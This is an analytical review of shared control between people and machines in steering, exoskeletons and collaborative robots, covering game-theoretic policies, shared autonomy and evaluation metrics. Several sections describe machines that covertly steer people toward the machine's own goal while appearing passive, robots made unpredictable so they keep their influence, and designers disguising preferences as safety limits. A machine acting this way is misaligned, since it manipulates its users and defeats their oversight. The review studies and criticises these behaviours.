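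The method doesn't depend much on these numbers. The machine also reached its optimum when it started from $L = 0$, and the researchers got similar results when they moved its optimum to points on a grid around zero. All three experiments gave the predicted pattern when repeated with 60 more people and non-quadratic cost functions. People in the earlier spring games often stopped well short of equilibrium, but they had to judge small differences in force, whereas people in these experiments could see their cost on a screen.

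The two-target example shows what such a policy could feel like in a physical task. Let partner 1 be the person, who would like the object at 1, and partner 2 the machine, with a target of 0.6. The machine's cost is zero if the object is at 0.6 and the person does all the work. It can bring this about with the policy

$$u_m = -0.85\,(u_h - 0.6)$$

The machine cancels 85 per cent of any push beyond 0.6, so pushing harder moves the object too little to be worth the effort. Pushing less brings a little help from the machine but leaves the object further from the person's target. The person's best choice is therefore exactly 0.6. At that point the machine applies no force, so a recording of the forces would appear to show a passive machine and a person acting freely. The machine's policy would be visible only if the person pushed differently. The person is still better off than in the Nash equilibrium,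 but the object ends up at the machine's target.

### Finding a minimum that only the person knows

*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) uses similar methods for the opposite purpose. In the paper's game, both partners have the same cost function, but only the person knows it. The machine has to watch what the person does and work out which pair of actions minimises this cost.

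The machine keeps an estimate $(\hat h, \hat m)$ of the best pair. In the scalar game, where each partner controls one number, every round has two trials:

1. The machine holds its action at $\hat m$. The person settles at some position $h'$.
2. The machine links its action to the person's by playing $m = (h - \hat h) + \hat m$. The person settles again, and this leaves the machine at $m''$.

It then updates the estimate:

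$$\hat h \leftarrow h', \qquad \hat m \leftarrow \hat m + \alpha\,(m'' - \hat m)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, as in the experiments, the new $\hat m$ is $m''$. In the first trial the person can improve only their own action, while in the second they can also move the machine, though only by moving their own hand. If the machine's action is too high, the person benefits from giving up some accuracy in $h$ to lower $m$, and this gives the machine a direction in which to adjust.

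The experiments used the cost $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, where $h$ and $m$ are measured from the best pair of actions. If the person responds perfectly, $\hat h$ is correct after one round, and the error in $\hat m$ then halves every round. An initial error of 0.65 in $\hat m$ alone would fall to 0.0006 in ten rounds.

Eighty people played the scalar game, ten from each of eight starting estimates around a circle of radius 0.65. They saw their cost as the size of a circle. After 20 ten-second trials, the machine's estimates had approached the true minimum from every starting point and closely matched the simulation. Twenty people played each of three larger games. In one, the person controlled one number and the machine two. In another, the person controlled two and the machine one. In the third, each controlled two. The estimates converged in all three games.

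The larger games took longer because the machine needs a separate trial for each link between one of the person's inputs and one of its own. The two-by-two game needed five trials per round. People needed 25 seconds per trial to find a minimum in two dimensions, so ten rounds took about 21 minutes. With four inputs each, a round would need 17 trials. The researchers also excluded people who failed repeated attention checks, which required them to find the minimum to within an eighth of the screen. Excluding them is reasonable in an online study, but it removes some of the people for whom the method would work worst.

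The algorithm can also be applied to the person in the game of Chasnov and colleagues, whose optimum is (0.1, 0.7). Isa and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which it converged for cost functions of this kind. If the machine starts from its own optimum and the person always responds perfectly, the estimates are:

| Round | $\hat h$ | $\hat m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.133 | 0.200 |
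| 2 | −0.067 | 0.478 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.723 |
| 7 | 0.107 | 0.708 |

A person who always makes the best available choice ends up at their own optimum if the machine uses this update rule, and at the machine's optimum if it uses policy gradient learning.

Convergence isn't guaranteed for every cost function. With the cost $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 - 2hm + \tfrac{9}{4}m^2$, in which the best $h$ depends strongly on $m$, the estimates move away from the minimum even if the person responds perfectly. Halving $\alpha$ fixes this case, but when the cost is unknown, we can't be sure in advance which step size is safe. Isa and colleagues leave the general conditions for convergence to future work.

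The main limitation is that the experimenters supplied the cost and displayed it. Isa and colleagues propose walking with an exoskeleton as the next test, because people are known to minimise the energy they use, which researchers can measure from their breathing. Current methods for tuning exoskeletons need that measurement, but this algorithm would need only the person's movements, so researchers could use the measurement as an independent check. The test would be demanding because people may take much longer to adapt their walking to a new setting than to move a cursor.

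### The same methods for help and manipulation

In both algorithms, the machine follows a policy that links its action to the person's, changes the slope of that link between trials, and records where the person settles. Policy gradient learning uses the machine's own cost to choose the next slope, while Isa and colleagues' rule uses the person's choices. This difference disappears if a designer gives the machine the same cost as the person, because steering the person to the machine's optimum then assists them.

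This makes manipulation hard to recognise by watching for a few minutes, because either machine would try small variations and the person would adjust to them. To tell the machines apart, an inspector would have to examine the update rule and the cost function, or test whether the machine settled at a different point when the person's preferences changed.

The people may not notice either. In a survey across all of Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, participants typically rated their own performance at −6 on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). The survey pooled the three methods, so we can't tell from it whether the people the machine steered felt any different. A few participants left comments, and none mentioned a partner working against them. They were right to think they had done well, since they had found the best position available after the machine changed which position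 was best.

Chasnov and colleagues argue from this that some algorithms may need limits to protect people's safety, autonomy and well-being when a machine's goals differ from a person's. They note that human reasoning has well-known bounds, while machines keep gaining computing power, data and better methods. They don't say what the limits should be. A cap on how fast or how strongly the machine responds would be easy to enforce, but the slope that steers the person to the machine's optimum is gentler than the one that lets the person lead, so a cap could do more harm than good. Restricting which costs the machine may use to adjust its policy would address the problem more directly. The experiments show that this kind of steering is possible in a simple game that lasts a few minutes. That is a good reason to study limits, but it doesn't show how serious the risk is on a road or in a clinic.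 *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) examines a more realistic setting, in which a program turns a user's biological signals into commands for a device.

### Whether people can steer back

A person may also reason at a higher level, considering how their behaviour will change the machine's policy instead of choosing the best action for its current one. Suppose the machine has reached $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ and the person then holds the cursor at 0.2, even though this makes the bar taller. With $h$ fixed, the machine's cost is lowest when $m = h$, so policy gradient learning gradually moves $L$ back towards 1. The person ends up with the human-led Stackelberg outcome, which is better for them than the machine's optimum.

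At the step size used in the experiment, though, a person using this strategy would have a higher cost for about eight rounds before being better off. The experiment had only ten rounds, so the strategy would not have benefited even someone who understood the machine completely overall. Someone who drives the same car every day would have plenty of time to benefit.

Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at its level, but note that the machine could then go a level higher, and so on indefinitely. They saw no sign of this escalation in practice and suggest that neither side had the resources for it. People also differ in how well they reason about an opponent. *Belief over reward in human and AI competition* measured how far individuals form beliefs about their opponent's beliefs and found that those who did so more performed better.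 *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* reports that the same person's ability to reason about others depends heavily on the game's complexity. A safeguard that relies on people out-thinking the machine would therefore protect only some people in some situations.

There is better evidence that people can learn to resist a machine that doesn't keep adapting to them. Sagheb and colleagues, who found that influence fades, included a test case in which an autonomous car earned reward for slowing a human driver down. The car treated each encounter as a new Stackelberg game, in which it led and assumed the driver would always give the best response. In 36 simulated encounters on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, 45 people online chose whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. By the end, the online group passed the car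 more often on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout, they had rarely yielded from the start. The ten drivers made more progress in all three settings. They had practised alone to an expert level beforehand, so their improvement probably came from learning about the autonomous car.

Steering through a policy may not lose its effect in the same way. The car's predictions became less accurate as drivers gained experience, but the policy $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ depends on the person finding their best response. More experience should therefore make it work better, unless the person starts to reason about how the policy changes.

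Machines can also respond to experienced people by becoming less predictable. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) makes three changes to the Stackelberg approach so that the robot's actions are both influential and unpredictable. Robots designed to be hard to anticipate kept their influence for longer. On a shared steering wheel, unpredictable actions would conflict with Abbink and colleagues' principle that each partner should be able to feel directly what the other is doing. A driver who can't anticipate the motor may also be less able to correct it in an emergency.

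## Dividing control so that it feels natural

Drivers who can't anticipate a motor have to grip the wheel firmly even when the motor is helping them. Engineers often say that control should be "intuitive" instead. The word can be given a testable meaning:

- People can predict what the machine will do. An experimenter could pause a simulator before a bend, ask which way the motor will pull, and check the answer.
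- People can correct the machine with little effort, which the experimenter can measure as the force and time it takes to change the machine's course.
- People need no instructions or explicit messages. After a few minutes of practice, someone who has read how the machine works should do no better than someone who hasn't.

Control could pass all these tests and still serve the machine's goal, as the experiments of Chasnov and colleagues suggest.

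### Averaging two commands

The simplest way to divide control is *blending*, in which the system carries out a weighted average of the two commands. Suppose that the person asks for the object to be at 1 and the machine asks for 0.6, their targets in the two-target example:

| Rule | Resulting position | What the person must ask for to get 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Machine's weight 80 per cent | 0.68 | 2.6 |
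| Machine intervenes only above 1.2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Machine intervenes only above 0.9 | 0.90 | Not possible |

A person can learn to compensate for fixed weights by exaggerating their movements. This is harder if the machine's weight rises with its confidence about the person's goal, because the same hand movement then has different effects at different times, and the person can't see the weight change. Shifting authority in this way limits the machine's influence while it is uncertain about the goal, but it also makes the machine hardest to correct when it is confident and wrong, as with the robot that mistook a smoothie for pasta sauce.

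Averaging can also turn two sensible commands into a bad one, as when a driver and a machine steer to opposite sides of an obstacle in Na and Cole's simulation.

### Overruling only some commands

Instead of averaging, a machine can carry out the person's command unless it is clearly bad. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early system of this kind. The machine learns a value $Q(a)$ for each available action, an estimate of the reward that will follow. It then picks the action most similar to the person's among those that satisfy

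$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

The tolerance $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the machine always takes the highest-valued action, to 1, where it always follows the human's input. If three actions have values of 10, 7 and 2, a tolerance of 0.6 allows the first two and a tolerance of 0.3 allows only the first.

Under this rule, the machine rejects the action it rates lowest at any tolerance below 1, even if the three values are 10, 9.9 and 9.8. This is awkward when goals differ, because a person who wants that action is overruled over a very small difference in value.

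The machine treats the person's command as one more sensor reading, and it needs no list of goals or model of the person. It learns from a reward with two parts. The designer writes one part, such as a penalty for tilting, and the other depends on whether the person's task succeeded. To save people's time, the researchers trained the machine in simulation before fine-tuning it with each person.

Twelve people played the video game Lunar Lander with and without a machine's help. Only the people could see the landing site. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the help than without it. The pairs also landed successfully more often than the machine did alone, but they crashed more often too. Participants found the help somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

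Four other people flew a real drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, and only the person knew which. The tolerance was 1 while they held down a key, so the drone followed their commands exactly, and it was 0 when they let go, so the machine controlled the drone. This is closer to traded control than to shared control. People usually turned the camera towards the object and then left the landing to the machine. That division of labour is easy to understand, but four people are too few to show how well it works in general.

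*Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) limits the machine's role to safety, so the machine doesn't need to know the person's goal. Between 60 and 100 times a second, the machine considers about 10,000 possible inputs and predicts where each would lead if the person held it steady. It discards the unsafe ones and applies the remaining input closest to the person's. If the person's own input is safe, the change is too small to notice.

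Twenty people drove a simulated race car and a two-wheeled balancing robot wherever they liked, trying only to keep the car on the road and the robot upright. They knew that a machine would sometimes help, but not how. With help, they stayed safe significantly longer in both tasks, and they strongly preferred having it and reported little frustration. This is fairly good evidence that people can use such a system without instructions, though the study compared the system only with no assistance.

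People also drove much less cautiously with the machine than alone, deliberately going to the edge of safety to test it.

### Helping with a manoeuvre

A machine that only prevents crashes can't help a driver overtake. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) designed a racing assistant that adds its own steering and acceleration to the driver's. It first has to infer whether the driver wants to pass the car ahead or stay behind it. In another version, it has to infer which side of that car the driver prefers. If it guesses wrong, its inputs work against the driver's.

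The researchers used reinforcement learning to train synthetic drivers for each goal, and saved copies at different levels of skill. The assistant then trained with these copies. It learned a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and that here also predicts the driver's goal. Its reward had three parts:

- a reward for finishing, with penalties for collisions and leaving the track;
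- a penalty for the size of its own inputs, which discourages it from taking over;
- the reward that an expert with the inferred goal would expect in the same situation.

The main results are for the five least skilled drivers with each goal. The table shows how the assistant changed the distance they covered and their score on their own reward function:

| Driver's goal | Distance, hairpin section | Own score, hairpin section | Distance, straight | Own score, straight |
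|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +71.8 m | −1.2 | +6.0 m | −0.4 |
| Stay behind | +60.5 m | +0.8 | +57.8 m | −0.1 |
| Keep left | +54.8 m | +1.4 | +5.0 m | +0.1 |
| Keep right | +27.2 m | +2.2 | −1.1 m | −2.8 |

With the assistant, drivers usually got further, but their own scores rose in only half of the cases. Many of these changes were smaller than the differences between drivers, so it's not clear that the assistant helped drivers get what they wanted. On the hairpin section, near-expert drivers who wanted to pass generally did worse with the assistant.

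Identifying the goal was not enough. A simpler assistant without a world model identified it with 98 per cent accuracy, yet regularly steered drivers off the track. When the researchers switched a driver's goal halfway through a run, the full assistant took four to eight seconds to get back above 90 per cent accuracy. A car going 30 metres per second travels 120 to 240 metres in that time.

No person drove with the assistant in these tests, but the researchers recorded 48 people racing without it to help choose the synthetic drivers' goals. Only six had a statistically significant preference for passing on one side. Most people probably choose a side to suit the situation, so a real driver's goal may change more often than a synthetic driver's.

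### Helping with a task the machine can't see

Some roadside maintenance vehicles have a long hydraulic arm. A person moves the arm with a joystick while a machine steers the vehicle, and the steering also moves the base of the arm. The machine could help by steering so that the arm stays on the path the operator intends, but it has no information about that path and often has no sensor for the arm's position.

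Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, use the operator's joystick movements as evidence about the error that the operator is correcting. If an operator's gain is 2 and their input is −1, the arm must be half a unit off its path. The machine's steering affects the arm too, so the estimate combines both inputs:

$$\hat x = \Xi_m u_m + \Xi_h u_h$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimate of the arm's errors, and the matrices $\Xi_m$ and $\Xi_h$ say how much each input reveals about them.

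To calculate these matrices, the researchers treat the interaction as a *potential game*. In such a game, one function describes every partner's incentives: if a partner changes its own input, the function changes by exactly as much as that partner's cost. The two-target example has one:

$$\Phi = S^2 - 2u_1 - 1.2u_2 + 0.1\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$$

Minimising $\Phi$ gives the Nash equilibrium in a single calculation, but it does not remove the conflict between the partners, who still make the same wasteful pushes.

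Exact potential functions exist only for some differential games. The researchers therefore look for a *near-potential game*, whose single cost function matches the partners' incentives to within a small error. They derive a limit on how far the predicted motion can stray as a result. The design has four steps:

1. Design a controller with full information, in a simulator or a test area where sensors can measure everything.
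2. Fit a near-potential game to the joint behaviour of this controller and the operator.
3. Use the fitted game to work out how the two inputs reveal the arm's errors.
4. Tune a new controller that uses only this estimate, until its steering closely matches that of the full-information controller.

Sixteen people with no experience of the simulator tried to keep the arm of a simulated tractor on a path. They used three controllers in random order without knowing which was which, and rated each from 0 to 10.

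| | Ignores the arm | Full information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average arm error | 0.502 m | 0.327 m | 0.349 m |
| Own performance | 4.94 | 7.50 | 6.75 |
| How intuitive the support was | 4.00 | 7.81 | 7.21 |
| How helpful the support was | 3.50 | 7.81 | 7.00 |

The limited-information controller reduced the error by a statistically significant 30 per cent compared with the one that ignored the arm. Varga and colleagues also conclude that it performed as well as the full-information controller, but their equivalence test doesn't support this. The test gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.43, and both would normally have to be below 0.05. The two controllers may well perform similarly, but the sample of sixteen people was too small to establish it.

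The intuitiveness ratings are encouraging, but all three ratings rise and fall together. People may have called a controller intuitive simply because it helped them do well. The study did not test whether they could predict what the tractor would do.

The controller also relies on one model of the operator, fixed in advance. In the simple example, if a tired operator corrects errors half as strongly as the model assumes, the machine would estimate the error at half its true size and so help less when the operator needs more help.

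The controller in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) continually re-estimates the operator's behaviour. It estimates the operator's gains from recent data, uses the Riccati equations to infer the operator's cost function from them, and then redesigns its own cost function to suit an overall objective set by the engineer. In a two-minute simulation, the operator's weight on the arm error fell from 50 to 0.5 halfway through, as it might with fatigue or fog. The adaptive controller, which updated itself every second, had about a tenth of the tracking error of a fixed one, though both errors were tiny, at under a quarter of a millimetre if the units are metres.

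Varga also tested the controller with a person using a joystick, but reports only sample paths, which look more accurate with adaptation. The new controller needs to measure the arm's errors, so it loses the main advantage of the 2022 design. It also responds the same way whatever the operator's reason for easing off, so if an operator stops correcting because the path itself is wrong, the machine would follow that path more closely.

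### Who makes room for an obstacle

Two partners carrying a long load have to keep the right distance apart and avoid obstacles together. These are *shared constraints*, because whether one partner's movement is allowed depends on where the other is. Suppose the partners must move aside by a total of one metre, and each tries to minimise the square of its own movement. Any split is an equilibrium, because neither partner can move less without causing a collision.

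Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, let the designer choose among such equilibria. Each shared constraint in their equations has a *multiplier*, which acts as a penalty for getting too close to breaking it. The person faces a share $\alpha$ of this penalty and the robot faces $1-\alpha$, where this $\alpha$ is a responsibility coefficient, unrelated to the tolerance above. In the one-metre example, the person moves $\alpha$ metres and the robot moves the rest.

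The choice matters most if the person doesn't do their part. If the person does nothing, the pair is half a metre short when the robot has planned for an equal split, but only five centimetres short when it has planned for $\alpha = 0.05$. If the person moves half a metre after all, the only drawback of the second plan is some unnecessary movement.

The researchers simulated this with a three-metre load and a person who followed a set path with random variations and never reacted to the robot. They ran 200 trials at each setting:

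| Person's share of responsibility | Avoided obstacles throughout | Average of the largest spacing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.12 m |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.12 m |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 0.20 m |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 0.38 m |

The robot also used about 8 per cent less effort at 0.05 than at 0.5, because it reacted earlier. The test favours low values because the simulated person never helped. Even the best setting failed in a quarter of trials. Pustilnik and Borrelli plan experiments with real people and robots.

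A robot can be responsible for most of the obstacle avoidance while the person keeps authority over where the load goes. The person needs to know about this division, because someone who expects the robot to do only half the avoiding may make room unnecessarily.

### Simple messages

People rely on explicit messages when their interests conflict, and requiring intuitive control to work without messages rules this out. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) measured how much messages help in repeated games between people and a learning algorithm called S# in *Cooperating with machines*. The games were not physical, but the players' interests only partly overlapped.

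S# first computes a set of strategies from the rules of the game. A strategy might be to propose taking turns and punish a partner who refuses, or to insist on the larger share. S# keeps an *aspiration level*, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable, and considers only strategies that could reach it. If the partner has proposed a plan, S# chooses among the strategies that fit it, if any do. It follows its chosen strategy for several rounds, announces what it intends to do, and moves its aspiration level towards the payoffs it has received.

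In the last of three studies, 66 people played three games against each other and S#. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor pairs of a person and S# cooperated often. When players could send messages from a fixed list at the start of each round, the rate of mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair.

In an earlier version of the paper, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) partly explain why pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people. S# usually did what it had announced and rarely stopped cooperating once cooperation was established. Many people broke their promises or stopped cooperating, which almost always lowered their own payoffs.

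The screen hid whether each partner was a person or a machine, but drivers know that their assistant is a machine. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people are more willing to lie to machines and cheat them. It also examines why, without messages, S# often fails to cooperate with people. In the study's game, two players took turns picking blocks of different values. The most profitable fair arrangement was to alternate who got the best set, so each player had to give it up in one round and trust the partner to do the same in the next.

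Pairs of people who could talk earned $1.08 per round, and silent pairs earned $0.67. None of the ten silent pairs found the alternating arrangement, and most settled for a safer, less profitable split. Without messages, two S# players often learned to alternate, but S# and a person often failed to cooperate at all. S# started with high aspirations, so it passed over the safe split that people preferred. A machine that has to cooperate without messages should probably start with what people are likely to try, even when a better arrangement exists.

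Steering is continuous, so there is no pause between rounds to send a message. A tug on the wheel can show the driver what the assistant intends, but it also starts to turn the car. The assistant could display its planned path before each bend. Unlike a display of current costs, a planned path stays accurate if the assistant follows it, but following it conflicts with giving way to the driver. It might be better for the assistant to announce a rule, such as that it will hold the centre of the lane until the driver steers.

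### When the machine should not give way

A machine that always yields is easy to correct, but it can't stop a person from making a dangerous mistake. If safety is only one term in the machine's cost function, the machine may sacrifice some of it for progress or comfort, and a determined person can overpower the machine. A fixed safety limit avoids both problems and can also reduce conflict.

Suppose the machine in the two-target example stops pulling towards 0.6 and instead cancels any push that would take the object past 0.7. If the person knows about this limit, their best choice is to push by exactly 0.7, because pushing harder gains them nothing. The machine then does no work, and the costs are 0.139 for the person and 0.01 for the machine, both far below their Nash values.

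The machine also achieves its goal almost exactly, which gives a designer a reason to present a preference as a safety limit. Staying on the road is a legitimate limit, but staying in the exact centre of the lane usually isn't. A reasonable test is whether crossing the limit would cause harm the driver would also want to avoid.

Even a legitimate limit is hard to enforce at the right moment. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from an obstacle, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so the driver can wait a quarter of a second before braking. A machine that projects the car's motion two seconds ahead at constant speed predicts a crash and intervenes immediately. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that their own system sometimes rejects safe inputs because it assumes that people will keep doing what they are doing. Intervening only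 at the last possible moment would avoid these false alarms but leave no margin for a wet road.

The machine's sensors can also be wrong. If a driver swerves around a cyclist that the camera has missed, the machine may judge that the car is leaving the lane for no reason. Limiting the motor's torque lets the driver override the machine in that situation, but it also lets a mistaken driver override a correct intervention. The right limit depends on whether the driver or the machine is wrong more often, and on how serious the results of each one's errors are.

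## Judging a system when interests only partly align

Any torque limit trades the driver's errors against the machine's, so a designer needs a way to judge the result for both. The game Chasnov and colleagues had people play shows why a single score is not enough. The table lists the costs at the game's main outcomes. The last two columns give the sum of the costs, first unweighted and then with the person's cost doubled.

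| Outcome | Cost to person | Cost to machine | Sum | Sum, person's cost doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.164 | 0.308 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.103 | 0.162 |
| Machine's optimum | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Person's optimum | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

### The sum depends on the units

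Baumann measures how socially desirable an outcome is by the sum of the rewards. By that measure, the machine's optimum is the best of these five outcomes. But the game doesn't fix the units of the two costs. Doubling the person's cost doesn't change any of their choices, yet it makes the conjectural outcome the best. Tripling it makes the person's optimum the best.

The same problem arises with real quantities. There is no natural way to convert a driver's effort into centimetres of lane error, so anyone who adds the two is deciding how much each partner's interests count. The machine's cost function also represents someone's interests, such as those of other road users, a clinic or the manufacturer, and these don't all deserve the same weight.

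### Harm compared with what?

Both partners have lower costs at the machine's optimum than at the Nash equilibrium. A developer could truthfully report that the steering machine cut the person's cost by a third, but that cost is still 20 per cent higher than in the human-led Stackelberg outcome.

A machine that does nothing is another possible baseline. If the machine stays at zero and the person responds as well as they can, the costs are 0.087 for the person and 0.018 for the machine. Compared with this baseline, the steering machine leaves the person 10 per cent worse off.

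The obvious baseline for a driver is the same car with the assistant switched off. The choice is harder for an exoskeleton, because wearing it with the motor off still puts weight on the arm and so differs from not wearing it at all. A developer who picks the baseline after seeing the results can often find one that makes the system look good.

### What the other measures miss

Several measures avoid adding the costs together. The table applies three of them to the same outcomes.

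| Outcome | Person's excess cost over the Pareto frontier | Person's regret | Product of gains over Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.035 | 0.041 | Machine loses |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Person's optimum | 0 | 0 | Machine loses |

**Distance from the Pareto frontier.** An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if neither partner's cost can fall without the other's rising, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such outcomes. Chasnov and colleagues traced the frontier by minimising $\gamma c_H + (1-\gamma)c_M$, a weighted sum of the human's and machine's costs, for values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Of the equilibria that people reached in the experiments, only the machine's optimum is on the frontier.

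The table's first column measures the distance as how much lower the person's cost could be with the machine's cost held fixed. At the Nash equilibrium, the machine's cost is 0.020, and the person's cost is 0.144 but could be 0.042. This measure detects waste well, but it can't detect unfairness, because an outcome that gives one partner everything gets a perfect score.

**Regret** is how much a partner could save by switching to a best response. It is zero for both partners at the Nash equilibrium by definition, even though that is the worst outcome in the table for the person. Regret also depends on whether the machine's action or its policy is held fixed. At the machine's optimum, the person could save 0.009 with the action fixed but nothing with the policy fixed, so regret measured against the policy shows no harm from steering.

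**Bargaining solutions** compare each partner's gains with what they would get if they failed to agree. The best known, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the outcome that maximises

$$(d_H - c_H)(d_M - c_M)$$

where $d_H$ and $d_M$ are the costs without an agreement. Changing the units of either cost multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. With the Nash equilibrium as the fallback, the best available costs are 0.074 for the person and 0.003 for the machine, both lower than in the human-led Stackelberg outcome. With an idle machine as the fallback, they are 0.062 and 0.007. The choice of baseline therefore still matters, and the calculation requires both cost functions. Baumann also lists different notions of fairness among the challenges for cooperation, and a product of gains is only one of them.

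**Wasted effort** can be measured without knowing anybody's goal. In the two-target example, the squares of the two Nash pushes add up to 8.29, whereas two equal pushes would hold the object in the same place with a total of 0.29. The difference is 88 per cent of the partners' combined cost. But the machine that steers the person to its own target in that example would score well on this measure because it applies no force at the end, and a rehabilitation robot that makes a patient work harder would score badly even though that is its job.

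**The person's own ratings** cover comfort, trust and frustration, which the calculations don't measure. In the surveys from Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, the median frustration rating was −4 on a scale from −10 to 10. Ratings can't reveal steering that people haven't noticed. Letting people choose which machine to use for a final trial also helps, since their choice shows a preference that a rating scale may miss.

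### Prescribed costs and real ones

Most of these measures require the person's cost function. Laboratory games define one, but Isa and colleagues point out that there is no baseline for judging their algorithm when people bring their own costs to a task with a robot.

Judging a system by the cost function that the machine has inferred is circular. An assistant that wrongly infers that its driver wants the centre of the lane would score well for keeping the car there. The evaluation needs evidence that the machine did not use, such as energy measured from the person's breathing. The wrist exoskeleton study, *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, sets a good example by reporting both partners' torques, muscle activity and tracking error separately, so readers can see work shifting from the person to the machine. Whether this shift counts as help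 depends on whether the person wanted to do less.

People also bring their own motives to tasks with prescribed costs. Chasnov and colleagues paid everyone a fixed $2, so participants had no financial reason to keep the bar small. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues paid 96 people according to their final rank in a game about crossing a junction. This gave participants a slight reason to want their partners to do badly, a motive that the game's scoring rule did not include.

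When nobody knows the cost function, an experimenter can still estimate how much better a pair could do by having one person play both roles. People who did this in the spring game of Braun and colleagues learned to cooperate. In a driving study, a driver could control the assistant's torque as well as their own, and the result would give a rough estimate of the joint optimum.

### Scores for both sides of a junction

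The junction game of Yang and colleagues shows how much we can miss by judging a system on only one player's score. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and each can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some for every change of speed. The first to cross gains 50. After a collision, the car's score is −100 and the pedestrian's is −150. The players don't share a physical control, but their interests partly align in the same way, because each wants to go first and neither wants to crash.

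The researchers gave a large language model different instructions for playing. It was too slow to play live, so they trained small networks to copy its decisions. Twenty-four new people then played 72 rounds each without knowing that they faced a machine. The paper gives the person's average score for the best strategy and most other results as percentage differences, which imply approximately these averages:

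| Machine's instructions | Machine's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the other player's intention first | 48 | 32 |
| Put avoiding collisions first | 47 | 60 |
| Follow three social norms | 52 | 68 |
| *Two people playing each other* | 42 | 42 |

The norms were to make the outcome predictable early, take the complementary role (go first if the other player yields, and yield if they don't), and respect whoever has the advantage in position or speed. This strategy was best for both sides.

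The other two strategies earned the machine almost equal scores. But people who faced the machine that worked out their intentions scored about half as much as people who faced the cautious one, and less than people who played each other. A developer who looked only at the machine's score would have had no reason to reject the strategy of working out people's intentions.

### Simulated, recorded and live partners

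Yang and colleagues also tested the language models against recordings of people. Each test lasted two seconds, because a recorded person can't react, so the situation soon becomes unrealistic. Here, telling the models to work out the other player's intention did not significantly reduce the estimated risk of a collision. With live people, the same instruction more than doubled the total score. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests measured different things, but the recorded tests gave little indication of how much the instruction would help with live people.

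Rankings based on software partners can mislead too. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms on six performance measures across a wide range of two-player games. When the partners were other algorithms, only S++ was among the best on every measure and at every game length. With people, S++ did not consistently establish cooperation, although it cooperated as often as people did with each other. S# is S++ with messages added.

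One compromise is to build a software stand-in from records of human play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) does this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, after finding no standard way to evaluate how well machines coordinate with unfamiliar people. Every research group can test its machine with the same stand-ins, so results are comparable. However, the stand-ins' behaviour is fixed during testing, whereas people may lose patience or learn to resist. For shared control, stand-ins could be used to reject bad machines early, but not to show that a machine works with people who adapt.

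### Partners who have never met the machine

A machine may do well with a familiar partner because the two have developed habits together, so testing it with new people shows whether it can adapt. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), people played three four-minute rounds of a cooperative game, each with a different machine. The researchers limited the machines to human speed so that none could gain an advantage by acting faster. The machine that estimated its partner's strategy earned higher team scores than the other two, and people rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than one of them.

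The study collected data from 119 people and removed those who were inactive or failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in its tests suggest that the score comparison used about 86 people and the ratings about 64. Removing people who weren't trying is reasonable, but the exclusions may also have removed people who gave up because the machine was frustrating.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes a related test that replaces the partner's policy halfway through a game. This would be useful in shared control, where a tired driver can behave like a different person. But both studies score the team as a whole, which is reasonable when the partners share a goal. When their goals differ, a team score would hide a one-sided result like the one in the junction game.

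*M3-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for mixed-motive games, with 24 tasks for language-model agents. In the planned human baseline, 50 people would complete every task twice, once with messages and once without. This design allows a fair comparison for each task and a separate measure of how much communication helps. However, participants would earn an hourly wage, so their points would have no cash value and they may be more generous than if something were at stake. The benchmark also has no forces or moving objects, so a good result would be little evidence of how a machine handles a steering wheel.

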